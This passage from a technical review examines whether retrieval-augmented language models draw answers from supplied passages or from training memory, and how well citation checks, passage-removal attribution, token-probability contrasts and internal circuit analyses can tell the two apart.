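These answers draw on both sources, since the model must have read the edited value and remembered the original one. They don't fit a two-label scheme, and how they are counted greatly affects the result. Abbas and colleagues count them as contextual because the answer asserts the edited value, which gives the 13.3% in the table. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 20.0%, and counting all 140 as answers from memory would raise it to 46.7%.

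Human judges leaned towards the last option, although it may seem perverse. Three graduate students each read the same 120 items from Qwen2.5-14B, half from each class, without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 82.8% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.658, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, in 75% to 81% of cases. In 18 of the 20 cases where the majority disagreed with the label, the procedure had labelled the answer contextual and the students thought it came from memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

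In an earlier and even more useful round of the same exercise, the judges disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of the unedited titles. Human checks are good at finding this kind of error, but they covered only one of the six models.

### From the edited answer back to the original

The students judged the second answer, which the model wrote after the edit. Whether the first answer came from memory must be inferred, and as with Paris and Rome, an answer from memory can be mistaken for one from the document, or the reverse.

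The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how wide the uncertainty is. Abbas and colleagues divided 425 of its labelled answers according to whether the model could also produce the value without the passages:

| | Kept the original value after the edit | Switched to the false value |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value without the passages | 29 | 191 |
| Could not | 6 | 199 |

The 199 answers at the bottom right are the clearest cases of reading, because the model failed to produce the value without the passage and changed it when the passage changed. For the 191 above them, the edit shows only that a passage could override the model's memory, so the original value could have come from either source. If all 191 and the 35 that never changed came from memory, memory would account for 53% of the original answers. If the model instead read the original passage every time and rejected the edited value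 in 35 cases, the share would be zero. The measured rate of 8.2% is compatible with both extremes, though neither is plausible.

In an older study, *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this difficulty by leaving the context true. They gave nine models up to 50 simple sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its subject. They then split each response into single facts and used an inference classifier to test whether the supplied sentences implied each one. With longer contexts, about 70% of the facts were implied by the supplied sentences. The researchers called these facts contextual and the remaining 30% parametric.

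This measures whether the context supports a statement, so it can't show where the 70% came from. When GPT-4o wrote about the Boeing 717 from sentences that described it as a jet airliner with two engines, its statement that the plane has two engines counted as contextual, though the model presumably knew that already. Tao and colleagues had checked that a model's response without any context closely resembled the supplied text. The 30% is more informative. GPT-4o added that the plane can carry 117 passengers, which it can't have read in the context because none of the sentences mentioned it. But the classifier makes mistakes here too, and some of the added facts were invented rather than remembered. The share also shrank to very little when the prompt told the models to use only the supplied context.

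### Citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+ chooses citations by matching words. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, usually two to four tokens long, and appended it to a different passage. A bare phrase like "Emperor penguin" provides no evidence, so they reasoned that a model that cited the altered passage was matching words. In cases where the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for another statement.

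The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation under conditions designed to produce one, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of citations. It is sometimes quoted as the main figure for post-rationalisation. Ordinary documents rarely contain a copy of the model's own wording, so the rate in normal use could be quite different.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run with nothing planted. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they planted four words of that answer in the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. When the words were planted in relevant but uncited passages,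 the citation moved for 14.0% of cited sentences on Natural Questions, the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates on three other sets were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%.

Scoring explains part of the gap between 14% and 57%. Wallat and colleagues excluded the roughly one-third of reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. Including them would lower the 57% to about 40%, so most of the gap must come from the model, the prompt or the choice of phrase.

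The control matters most for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Counting any citation of the altered passage gives a raw rate of 79% to 90%, but the rate without planted words is 100% because the researchers chose passages the model had already cited. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the planted words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked at the relevant statement, so this selection effect can't explain their 55%.

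The meaning of a moved citation is less clear. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may be following an instruction to answer from the passages. The model could also have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then cited the wrong passage number. The planting test shows that word matching influences citations, but not how many answers came from memory.

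Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Their rates on Natural Questions were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, practically the same as the original model's. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, so the results don't show how the agents cite when they run their own searches.

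### Frontier models in 2026

No published study appears to measure how often the frontier models of 2026 cite a document for an answer that came from memory. The nearest studies test whether these models accept false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about health, psychology and economics. It used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no document. When given a document that argued for a wrong answer, the models adopted that answer in most cases, although the GPT and Claude models did so less often than the others.

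Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. In the study by Luo and colleagues, a model that flagged the conflict usually kept its own answer, whereas Qwen2.5-14B had earlier objected but still reported the false value. Some Gemini and Qwen responses also objected and then reported the false value. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the text meant for the user, so a reader would often see no sign of it.

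How the conflict is presented can also affect how often models follow the context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed a contradicting context 98.2% of the time when it appeared in a single message, but 84.0% when the conflict developed over several turns. A Claude model's rate fell from 94.2% to 85.1%, while Gemini's barely changed. Without a document, the three models had answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they may have had little knowledge for the document to contradict.

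*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) points in the other direction. It reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave highly relevant answers to scientific questions but scored poorly on a measure of whether the supplied documents supported their claims. The paper concludes that the models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. Low support is reasonable evidence that the content came from somewhere other than the documents. But it doesn't help with the harder cases, in which the documents contain the claim and the model may still have answered from memory.

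It is unclear whether the rise that Abbas and colleagues found within the Qwen family continues in much larger models. A model that knows more can answer more from memory, but the newest models mostly defer to a document in a single prompt. The substitution test would be fairly easy to run on them. Abbas and colleagues used only open models because their detectors need token probabilities, but the labels require only an edited prompt and a second answer, which any paying customer can get.

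## Can citation checks, document removal or token probabilities tell the two apart?

Editing the passages and asking again requires generating a second answer for every claim, so an operator would prefer a score for the answer the user already has. Abbas and colleagues compared ten such scores on claims they had labelled by counterfactual value substitution. Claims that kept their original value after the edit were labelled as coming from memory, and the AUCs in the table measure how well each score picks them out.

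| What the score measures | Mean AUC over six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the output distribution at the disputed token without the passages | 0.789 | 0.671–0.900 |
| Change in uncertainty at the disputed token without the passages | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
| Change in the answer's perplexity without the passages (ConSens) | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| How well the answer's probability holds up with only the cited passage | 0.674 | 0.596–0.807 |
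| Change in the sentence's likelihood without the passages | 0.669 | 0.596–0.725 |
| Effect of removing one passage at a time, summed | 0.615 | 0.552–0.679 |
| Effect of removing one passage at a time, largest | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Effect of removing the cited passage | 0.594 | 0.521–0.692 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |
| Preference between answers with and without retrieval (TrustMargin) | 0.462 | 0.380–0.525 |

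None of these methods was built to identify the source of an answer, so a low AUC doesn't mean a method is bad at its intended job. Abbas and colleagues also reimplemented the quantity behind each method instead of running the published software. Many of the extreme values come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only six positive cases.

### Checking whether a passage supports the claim

In an entailment check, a natural language inference model estimates the probabilities that a passage entails a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. A citation checker accepts the claim if the entailment probability is high. Abbas and colleagues used a small model, DeBERTa, and took each claim's highest entailment score over all the retrieved passages, so that a wrong citation number wouldn't count against it. The mean AUC was 0.514, and the interval for every model included the chance level of 0.5. On Qwen2.5-1.5B,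 claims from memory scored slightly higher than claims from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues consider this failure structural. A model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a checker finds that the passage supports the answer. This must be right in ordinary use, since even a perfect checker will approve such a post-rationalised citation.

But their experiment doesn't test that situation, because the edit removed the remembered value from the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from context. A plain text search for the value in the cited passage would therefore have had an AUC of about 0.98. The entailment model, given only the cited passage, had an AUC of 0.532 (interval 0.415 to 0.646).

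The average entailment scores also suggest that the verifier was weak. Claims from memory averaged 0.329 even though the passage contradicted them, higher than the 0.214 for claims from context, whose value the passage nearly always contained. The verifier therefore missed both support and contradictions. One possible reason is that a sentence in an answer often contains several facts, and a passage that confirms one, such as a date, may not confirm the others.

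Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with three other verifiers to rule out the possibility that the first was simply a bad one. The 24 resulting AUCs averaged 0.532, and none exceeded 0.579 when the smallest Qwen model was excluded. The researchers take this consistency as support for the structural explanation. However, all four verifiers are small models trained for the same task, and they could easily all be weak at handling numbers.

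That weakness has a long history. *EQUATE* (2019) took pairs of news sentences in which the first implied the second, and changed a number in the second so that it no longer followed. The accuracy of an early GPT model fell from 72.04% on the original pairs to 51.18% on the altered ones. The drop overstates the harm to a citation checker, because in 42.7% of its errors the model judged the pair neutral, which a checker would still treat as unsupported. *NumPert* (2025) found that much newer models also make many mistakes on claims with altered numbers. They did worst with masked and negative numbers, though, which differs from swapping one year for another.

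The chance-level AUC is therefore better evidence about small entailment models than about the attribution blind spot. A large language model acting as verifier would probably do much better on the edited passages, but this wouldn't help an operator, whose passages are unedited. On unedited passages, even the text search's AUC would fall from 0.98 to about 0.5, because the search would find the value in the cited passage whether the model had taken it from there or from memory.

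### Removing passages one at a time

Other methods look for the text that caused an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this contributive attribution and uses corroborative attribution for finding text that supports the answer. The two can give different results when a model misreads a sentence, because the sentence caused the resulting error but nothing in the passage supports it.

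The simplest contributive method is leave-one-out. The software removes one passage, keeps the answer fixed, and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the score for passage s_i as

score(s_i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s_i)

where R is the response, Q the question and C the full context. This takes one pass through the model for the full context and one for each passage, so five passages need six passes. Abbas and colleagues tried both the largest of these scores and their sum, and the AUC was about 0.61 either way. They also tried two scores based on the cited passage. Necessity is the fall in the answer's probability when that passage is missing, and sufficiency is how well the probability holds up when it is the only one left. The mean AUCs were 0.594 and 0.674.

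ContextCite removes random combinations of sentences from the context and records the probability p of the original answer each time. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter, so ContextCite can work with few combinations. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 combinations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

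Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that ContextCite predicts well how an answer's probability will change with further removals. It also ranked text planted to hijack the model as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. But when Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, using 64 combinations per claim, its AUC for separating memory from context was 0.507.

### Why redundancy defeats removal

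Removing one source changes little if another can take its place. Suppose a model gives "2007", the year of the first iPhone, a probability of 0.95 if it can get the date from any source and 0.05 if it can't (invented figures). The table shows the scores a passage containing the date would receive, ignoring the slight shrinkage that LASSO adds.

| Where the model can get the date | Leave-one-out score of each passage | ContextCite score of each passage |
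|---|---|---|
| One passage | 2.94 | 5.89 |
| Two passages | 0 | 2.94 |
| One passage and memory | 0 | 0 |

When two retrieved passages give the same date, leave-one-out scores each at zero, because the other is still there when one is removed. ContextCite does better because half of the random combinations that leave out one passage also leave out the other, so each gets half the score a single passage would have received. Both methods fail when the second source is the model's memory, because removing passages doesn't change the weights. The retrieved passage then scores zero even if the model copied the date from it.

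Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the first kind of redundancy in long illustrated documents, which often show a number in a chart and repeat it in the text. They ran ContextCite on facts that appeared once and facts that appeared several times. When a fact had copies, the annotated passage scored about a third as much as a lone passage, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a lone passage, as in the invented example.

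They also covered up parts of the pages and asked four models to answer again. When they covered only the annotated location of a fact that had copies, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, the usual test would have indicated that the location didn't matter, although the answer depended on the fact stated there. These questions were selected because their facts had copies, but such questions aren't rare. In one benchmark of retrieved passages and images, 28% of questions had an item outside the official evidence that supplied a required fact on its own. Retrieval makes this more likely because it selects passages that resemble the question and therefore each other.

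The remedy for copies is to remove them all at once. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) groups passages with equivalent content and removes one group at a time. Yuan and colleagues used a model to find the copies, and covering those had 78% of the effect of covering every annotated copy. But they point out that covering copies tests only whether the answer depends on the fact. If the fact appears in two regions, covering either or both can't show which one the answering model used.

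The model's memory also can't be grouped with the passages and removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that their method would indicate an answer from memory by attributing it to no part of the context. That may well be true, but low scores don't establish that the model answered from memory, because a model that knew the date and still copied it would produce the same scores. About half of the claims in which Qwen2.5-7B followed the edit had a value it also knew, so many of the negative cases in the comparison would have looked like answers from memory.

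### Measuring the change in the whole distribution

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, propose a variant of leave-one-out called ARC-JSD. It removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, including those it didn't choose. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q) / 2,

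JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, or one bit. A sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over all tokens in the response.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, ARC-JSD identified the annotated evidence sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods. But the annotations mark the sentences that support the right answer, so this accuracy doesn't directly measure which sentence the model used.

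Li and colleagues recommend that a system report that it used no passage if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. They take scores that low to mean that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. But two sentences that state the same fact can also both score close to zero. The threshold is also hard to apply because the examples seem to use a different scale. In one, the model answers "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" to a question about who founded a shipyard, and the highest-scoring sentence gets 41.86. With at most one bit per token, this answer couldn't reach that score even if every letter were a separate token.

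In the same study, Li and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that respond to the removed sentence. They converted the output of each attention head and each MLP (a block that processes every token position separately) into probabilities for the next token, and measured how much these changed when the most relevant sentence was missing. The attention heads that changed most were mostly in the higher layers, while the most affected MLPs were in the middle and higher layers. Because the conversion uses the model's final output step, it may suit later layers better and make them look more important than they are.

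They tested these findings by interfering with the components. Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads shifted the output by 2.23 on their measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random figure varied by 0.76 either way, so the difference is modest. In another test on 200 selected questions, they weakened the five top-scoring heads and MLPs whenever these pushed away from the response. This reduced how often Qwen2-7B contradicted the correct answer in its context from 13.4% to 8.2%, while weakening five random ones reduced it only to 12.7%. The components evidently affect how the model handles its context, but the tests don't show whether they were active when the model could have answered from memory.

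### Comparing probabilities with and without the passages

The most successful scores in the comparison remove all the passages at once and look at a single token. The software runs the finished answer through the model twice, once with the passages and once without, and reads off the probabilities at the position of the disputed value. For a value v, the context contrast is

Δ log p(v) = log p(v | question, passages, answer so far) − log p(v | question, answer so far)

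A small contrast is a sign that the model has memorized the answer. Suppose the probability of "2007" is 0.98 with the passages (these figures are also invented). If the model has memorized the date and the probability is 0.90 without the passages, the contrast is 0.09. If it hasn't and the probability is 0.02, the contrast is 3.89.

Abbas and colleagues' main version replaces log p(v) with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

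H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over all possible tokens w

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. The score is the change in entropy when the passages are removed, and its mean AUC was 0.788. Measuring the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead gave almost the same result, 0.789.

Averaging the contrast over a whole sentence dilutes it, because only one of the roughly dozen tokens in a sentence from these answers carries the disputed value. If the other tokens didn't change, the average contrast in the iPhone example would be 0.007 for a remembered date and 0.32 for an unknown one. In practice, the passages also influence the wording, so the other tokens do change, and this noise can hide the difference. Abbas and colleagues found a mean AUC of 0.669 for sentences. Looking at the single token improved the result on all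 six models, but only three of the improvements were statistically significant.

ConSens, which Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, designed for whole answers, reduces the noise by ignoring words such as "the" and "and" and any word that also appears in the question. For the remaining words it calculates the perplexity, which in their version is the average of 1/p. If P_E is the perplexity with an empty context and P_C the perplexity with the documents, their formula simplifies to

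ConSens = (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C)

In their example, the answer describes David Baker as a biochemist and computational biologist. The score is based on the words "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". Their average perplexity is 3,978 without a document and 186 with a sentence about Baker's work on proteins, which gives a score of 0.91. A sentence about a footballer of the same name makes the answer less likely and gives a score of about −0.9.

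Vankov and colleagues report AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93, far above the 0.699 that Abbas and colleagues found, but their tests were easier. One experiment compared answers that ChatGPT had written with and without a document. The other two kept the answer the same and compared contexts with and without the text it was based on. They also computed the scores with Llama 3.2 1B, although ChatGPT and GPT-4o had written the answers. The scores therefore measure how much a document helps the small model predict the answer, which may differ greatly from how much the larger models needed it.

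The lowest scorer, TrustMargin, also compares probabilities but has a different purpose. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, start with two finished answers from the same model, y_D without retrieval and y_R with it, and want to choose the better one. They combine two differences:

M = [ℓ_D(y_R) − ℓ_D(y_D)] + 0.5 × [Δ(y_R) − Δ(y_D)]

Here ℓ_D(y) is the average log probability of the tokens in answer y given only the question. Δ(y) is how much the average rises when the question is added to the passages, which discounts words that are likely only because the passages contain them. The system keeps the retrieved answer if M is above −1.5. TrustMargin raised the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of Llama-3.1-8B to 42.61, compared with 37.25 without retrieval and 36.28 with it. But if both answers are "Paris", every term cancels and M is zero, so neither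 M nor the text of the answer shows whether it came from memory or from the passages.

### Probabilities read while the passages are present

A detector that needed only the original run would be more convenient, but Abbas and colleagues found that the probability and entropy of the disputed value, with the passages in the prompt, gave almost no information about whether it came from memory or retrieved text. On five of the six models, the intervals for both AUCs included 0.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUCs were 0.502 and 0.501. The exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B, where both AUCs were 0.191, but Abbas and colleagues decline to interpret this result because it rests on only six positive cases.

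Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a passage containing the date leads the model to give that date a high probability, whether or not it learned the date in training. In the iPhone example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02 both rise to 0.98. This applies only to output probabilities. Hidden states or attention might still differ, but the study didn't test methods that read them.

The run without the passages, by contrast, contains nearly all the useful information. Excluding Qwen2.5-0.5B, the entropy without the passages and the change in entropy both have an average AUC of 0.770 over the other five models, so subtracting the run with the passages apparently adds nothing on these models. The best detector in the comparison could work about as well without the documents, which is strange for a method meant to show whether a model used them.

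These AUCs also assume that the detector knows which token to check. Abbas and colleagues knew because they had chosen the value to edit, but an operator receives only an answer. So the researchers also scored every year or other number in each answer that didn't appear in the question, and used the most suspicious one. This requires no extra passes, because each run already gives the probabilities at every position. The answers from Qwen2.5-7B contained 3.8 such numbers on average, and the disputed one ranked first 51.3% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. The AUC for the change in entropy fell from 0.760 to 0.668. (The 0.760 is slightly below the model's usual 0.776 because this test ran the whole answer through the model instead of one sentence.) If an answer's key fact is a name, the detector would need another way to find the words to check.

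### What the model knew and what it used

The contrast depends heavily on the run without the passages, so it mainly measures whether the model could already answer from memory. A model that could do so can still take the answer from the passage.

An even simpler test shows how much of the entropy contrast's success could come from detecting what the model already knows. Suppose an operator asks every question without the passages and flags a claim if the model still produces the value. For Qwen2.5-7B, this would flag 29 of the 35 claims from memory and 191 of the 390 from context, for an AUC of 0.67. The entropy contrast has an AUC of 0.776, so a test that measures only whether the model knows the value achieves more than half of the contrast's improvement over guessing.

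Abbas and colleagues checked this more directly by splitting the claims according to whether Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without the passages. The AUC was 0.812 for the 205 claims where it couldn't, although only six of these were positive cases, and 0.651 for the 220 where it could. The second group is the important one because both sources were available for its claims.

Even the AUC of 0.651 may not reflect whether the model used the passage. The model surely knew some of the 220 facts better than others, and the contrast is smaller for the ones it knew better. A model that is very sure of a date is also more likely to reject an edit that contradicts it, and claims are labeled "parametric" when the model rejects the edit. The contrast could therefore predict which claims will resist an edit without detecting how the model produced the original answer. Even if the model had copied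 all 220 values from the unedited passages, it would still have known some better than others, and the AUC might be the same.

As with asking again without the passages, a large contrast is still strong evidence that the model needed them, but a small one is less informative. Abbas and colleagues regard separating knowledge from use as the main open problem.

### When a warning is worth showing

An imperfect detector could still be worth using if its warnings did more good than harm. Suppose a system flags a share b of its claims as possibly coming from memory, and a fraction p of those flags are correct. This fraction is the precision. Let a false flag cost 1, for the reader's time and lost trust in a sound citation, and let a missed claim from memory cost c. Each correct flag then saves c, and each false flag costs 1, so the expected gain per claim is

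b × [p × c − (1 − p)] = b × [p(1 + c) − 1]

This is positive only if p > 1 / (1 + c).

If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and the precision must exceed 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found for any model, however few claims they flagged, was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. Of every 100 flags at that precision, 45 would correct a misleading citation and 55 would cast doubt on a good one, so the system would mislead readers more often than if it flagged nothing.

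Precision is this low despite a respectable AUC because answers from memory are rare. For Qwen2.5-7B, 8.2% of the labelled claims came from memory, about one for every 11 from context. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag memory claims at 11 times the rate of context claims. The simple test of asking without the passages flags them at only 1.7 times the rate, so its precision is 13%. Qwen2.5-14B came closest to a precision of 0.5, mainly because the evaluation appears to leave out the 140 answers containing objections to the passages. That raised the share of claims from memory to one in five, so a flag was more likely to be correct.

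The assumption that misses and false flags are equally bad is debatable. Abbas and colleagues note that a missed claim leaves the reader with a false account of its source, whereas a false flag only leads them to check a sound citation. At a precision of 0.45, a miss has to be only 1.22 times as bad as a false flag (c = 1.22) for flagging to break even. When c is 3, the required precision falls to 0.25, and flagging would reduce the weighted total of errors by 32.1% on Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% on Llama, but not at all on the other three models. The largest reduction they found was 46%, on Qwen2.5-14B, with c at 5 and more than a third of the claims flagged. Readers who see a warning on every third claim might soon ignore all warnings, which would make each false flag more harmful than the calculation assumes.

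The rule also requires a realistic estimate of the share of claims that come from memory, which for Qwen2.5-7B's original answers could be anywhere from zero to 53%. In ordinary use, an operator therefore can't calculate the precision of the flags or tell whether they would be worth using.

A flag might be more useful for choosing which claims to test further than for warning readers. The detector needs only two passes and no new text, so an operator could score every claim and run the edit only on the most suspicious ones. A false flag would then use some computing time instead of reducing a reader's trust, and c could be large enough to make flagging worthwhile even at low precision. The edit would still test only which source the model follows when its memory and the document conflict, but for an operator who is about to correct a dosage, that may be more useful to know than where the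 original claim came from.

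## How do stored knowledge and a retrieved document act inside the model?

Output probabilities can show that a model needed a passage to answer a question. But if the model could have answered without the passage, they can't show whether it used the passage anyway. Researchers have therefore traced the model's internal computation, looking for the components that copy a word from the prompt and those that recall it from memory. Most of these experiments used passages that contradict the model's memory, or answers that turned out to be wrong, so the results may not apply when the passage and the model's memory give the same correct answer.

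### Two routes to one word

Each layer updates the hidden state at a token position by adding to it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the update at position i and layer l as

x_i(l) = x_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here a is the output of the attention heads and m is the output of the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

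An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It takes the weighted average of the hidden states at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the hidden state at the current position. In a copying head, the transformation raises the probability of the token with the most weight. In the document route, a copying head at the end of the prompt copies the answer from the retrieved passage. For example, if the passage contains "The capital of France is Paris", the head can put its weight on "Paris" and make it the likely answer.

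A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so it can't fetch anything from the passage. Its output is a sum over thousands of neurons:

m = Σ c_j v_j, where c_j = σ(x · k_j)

Each neuron has a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The better the hidden state x matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds. For example, training could produce a key that matches the hidden state at "France" and a value that makes "Paris" more likely, although a real fact probably involves many neurons.

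The memory route starts with these associations but also needs attention. In the account by Jin and colleagues, early feed-forward layers enrich the hidden state at "France" with facts about the country. Attention then carries the rest of the question to the last position, and heads in later layers bring "Paris" there from the position of "France". Both routes therefore end with an attention head, which reads from the word "Paris" on the document route and from the word "France" on the memory route. The common shorthand that equates attention with the document and feed-forward layers with memory is too simple.

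In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied recall without a document by asking models which continent a country is in. They separated the part of the hidden state that specifies the country from the part that holds the answer. When a question named two countries, changing the country part had less effect in later layers, while changing the answer part still mattered. This shift happened at different layers in different models, so a detector that reads one particular layer may not work on another model.

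The two routes merge in the hidden state at the last position. Let w be the vector the model uses to score "Paris". Ignoring a final rescaling, the score is

s("Paris") = w · x(0) + Σ w · a(l) + Σ w · m(l)

Suppose, using invented figures, that copying adds 6 to the score and recall adds 2, or the reverse. The total is 8 in both cases, and the output probability reflects only the total. Someone with access to the model can read each term separately, so a detector might identify the source even when the text doesn't reveal it. But the terms aren't independent, because later layers compute their output from the running total. A "Paris" copied early can therefore change how much the later layers add.

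### When the passage names Rome

Jin and colleagues developed their account using two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested only capitals that the models knew and put a false statement before each question, such as "The capital of France is Rome." GPT-2 XL gave the capital it had memorized 59.2% of the time and the false one 40.8% of the time.

They first switched off components in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Switching off early feed-forward layers changed the answer's probability a lot, while switching off late ones hardly changed it. Attention to the last position mattered in the middle and late layers. They then blocked attention from the last position to particular words. When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected. Blocking "France" in the passage made "Paris" less likely, which shows that the model was using a word in the passage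 to recall what it already knew. Attention to a passage therefore doesn't prove that the model copied from it.

Jin and colleagues ranked the heads by the difference between their sensitivity to the remembered answer and their sensitivity to the passage's answer. They labeled the 5% that leaned most toward memory as memory heads and the 5% that leaned most toward the passage as context heads. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, each group contained 60. Removing heads chosen by a more precise version of this test raised the use of memory across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing a different selection of heads raised the use of the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen only on capital cities also affected other subjects, but less strongly. On questions about continents, GPT-2 XL's use of memory rose only from 41.5% to 53.1%. Jin and colleagues caution that these heads may also have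 other functions.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied what makes a model copy. They used ATLAS, a model trained together with its search component. Unlike most current models, it has a separate encoder that processes the passage before a decoder writes the answer. They too kept only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without a passage, and then replaced the answer in the passage with a false one.

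In one example, ATLAS was asked for the capital of Sweden. It answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 when the passage stated that Milan became the capital of Sweden in 1634, but "Stockholm" when the passage called Milan the capital of Italy. It also answered "Milan", with a probability of 0.98, when the passage stated only that Milan became well known in Sweden, but "Stockholm" when the words "in Sweden" were missing. The country's name was apparently enough to trigger copying, even though the passage did not answer the question. Farahani and Johansson conclude that ATLAS has one mechanism for determining whether a passage is relevant and another for copying from it, and that it relies more on the passage than on memory when it can use either.

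Neither study's main measure works when the sources agree. Farahani and Johansson use a source margin, the model's score for the answer in the context minus its score for the answer it remembers:

log P(answer in the passage) − log P(remembered answer)

If both answers are "Paris", the margin is zero whatever happens inside the model, and so is the difference that Jin and colleagues use to sort heads. Researchers can still find the heads when the answers conflict and then check which of them are active when the answers agree, but this works only if the heads do the same job in both situations.

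### When both sources name Paris

Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, come closer to the case where stored knowledge and the document agree. They took 1,209 prompts about known facts and had GPT-4 write a context for each, with no mention of making it false. They then compared how Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-2 each behaved with and without the context.

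Ghosh and colleagues first use causal tracing, a form of causal mediation. They corrupt part of the prompt, such as the name of the subject, which makes the right answer less likely. They then restore one hidden state from the uncorrupted run and measure how much of the lost probability returns, which is that state's indirect effect. Adding the context reduced the indirect effect at the subject's last token about 10-fold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. Since earlier work had linked this position to recall, they conclude that the models hardly use their memory when they have a context.

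That conclusion is too strong, because redundancy could produce the same drop. Suppose, with invented figures, that corrupting "France" lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.10 without a passage. With a passage, the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, because the model can still copy the word from it. Restoring a hidden state can then raise the probability by up to 0.80 in the first case but only 0.03 in the second. The largest possible effect is about 27 times smaller, even if recall works exactly as before.

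Their second method, attention knockout, has the same weakness. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject reduced the answer's probability by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2 without context, but by less than 5% with it. The models may have stopped recalling the answer, or copying it from the context may have made up for the loss. The test could also have missed some recall if it blocked only the subject in the question, since Jin and colleagues found that a model can recall a fact from the subject's name in the passage.

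The third measure avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the run. When the context was present, the subject's contribution to the last position through attention fell 1.6-fold in Llama-2 and 7-fold in Phi-2, and the answer word in the context contributed considerably more than the subject. This is fairly good evidence that the models took the answer from the context, but weaker evidence that they stopped recalling it, particularly for Llama-2. Attention weights add up to 1, so a longer prompt leaves less for each word, including the subject.

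In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming Paris, which matched the model's memory, and one naming Rome. The model chose the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different words suggested that the model was no longer getting "Paris" from the word "France" but copying it from the supporting statement.

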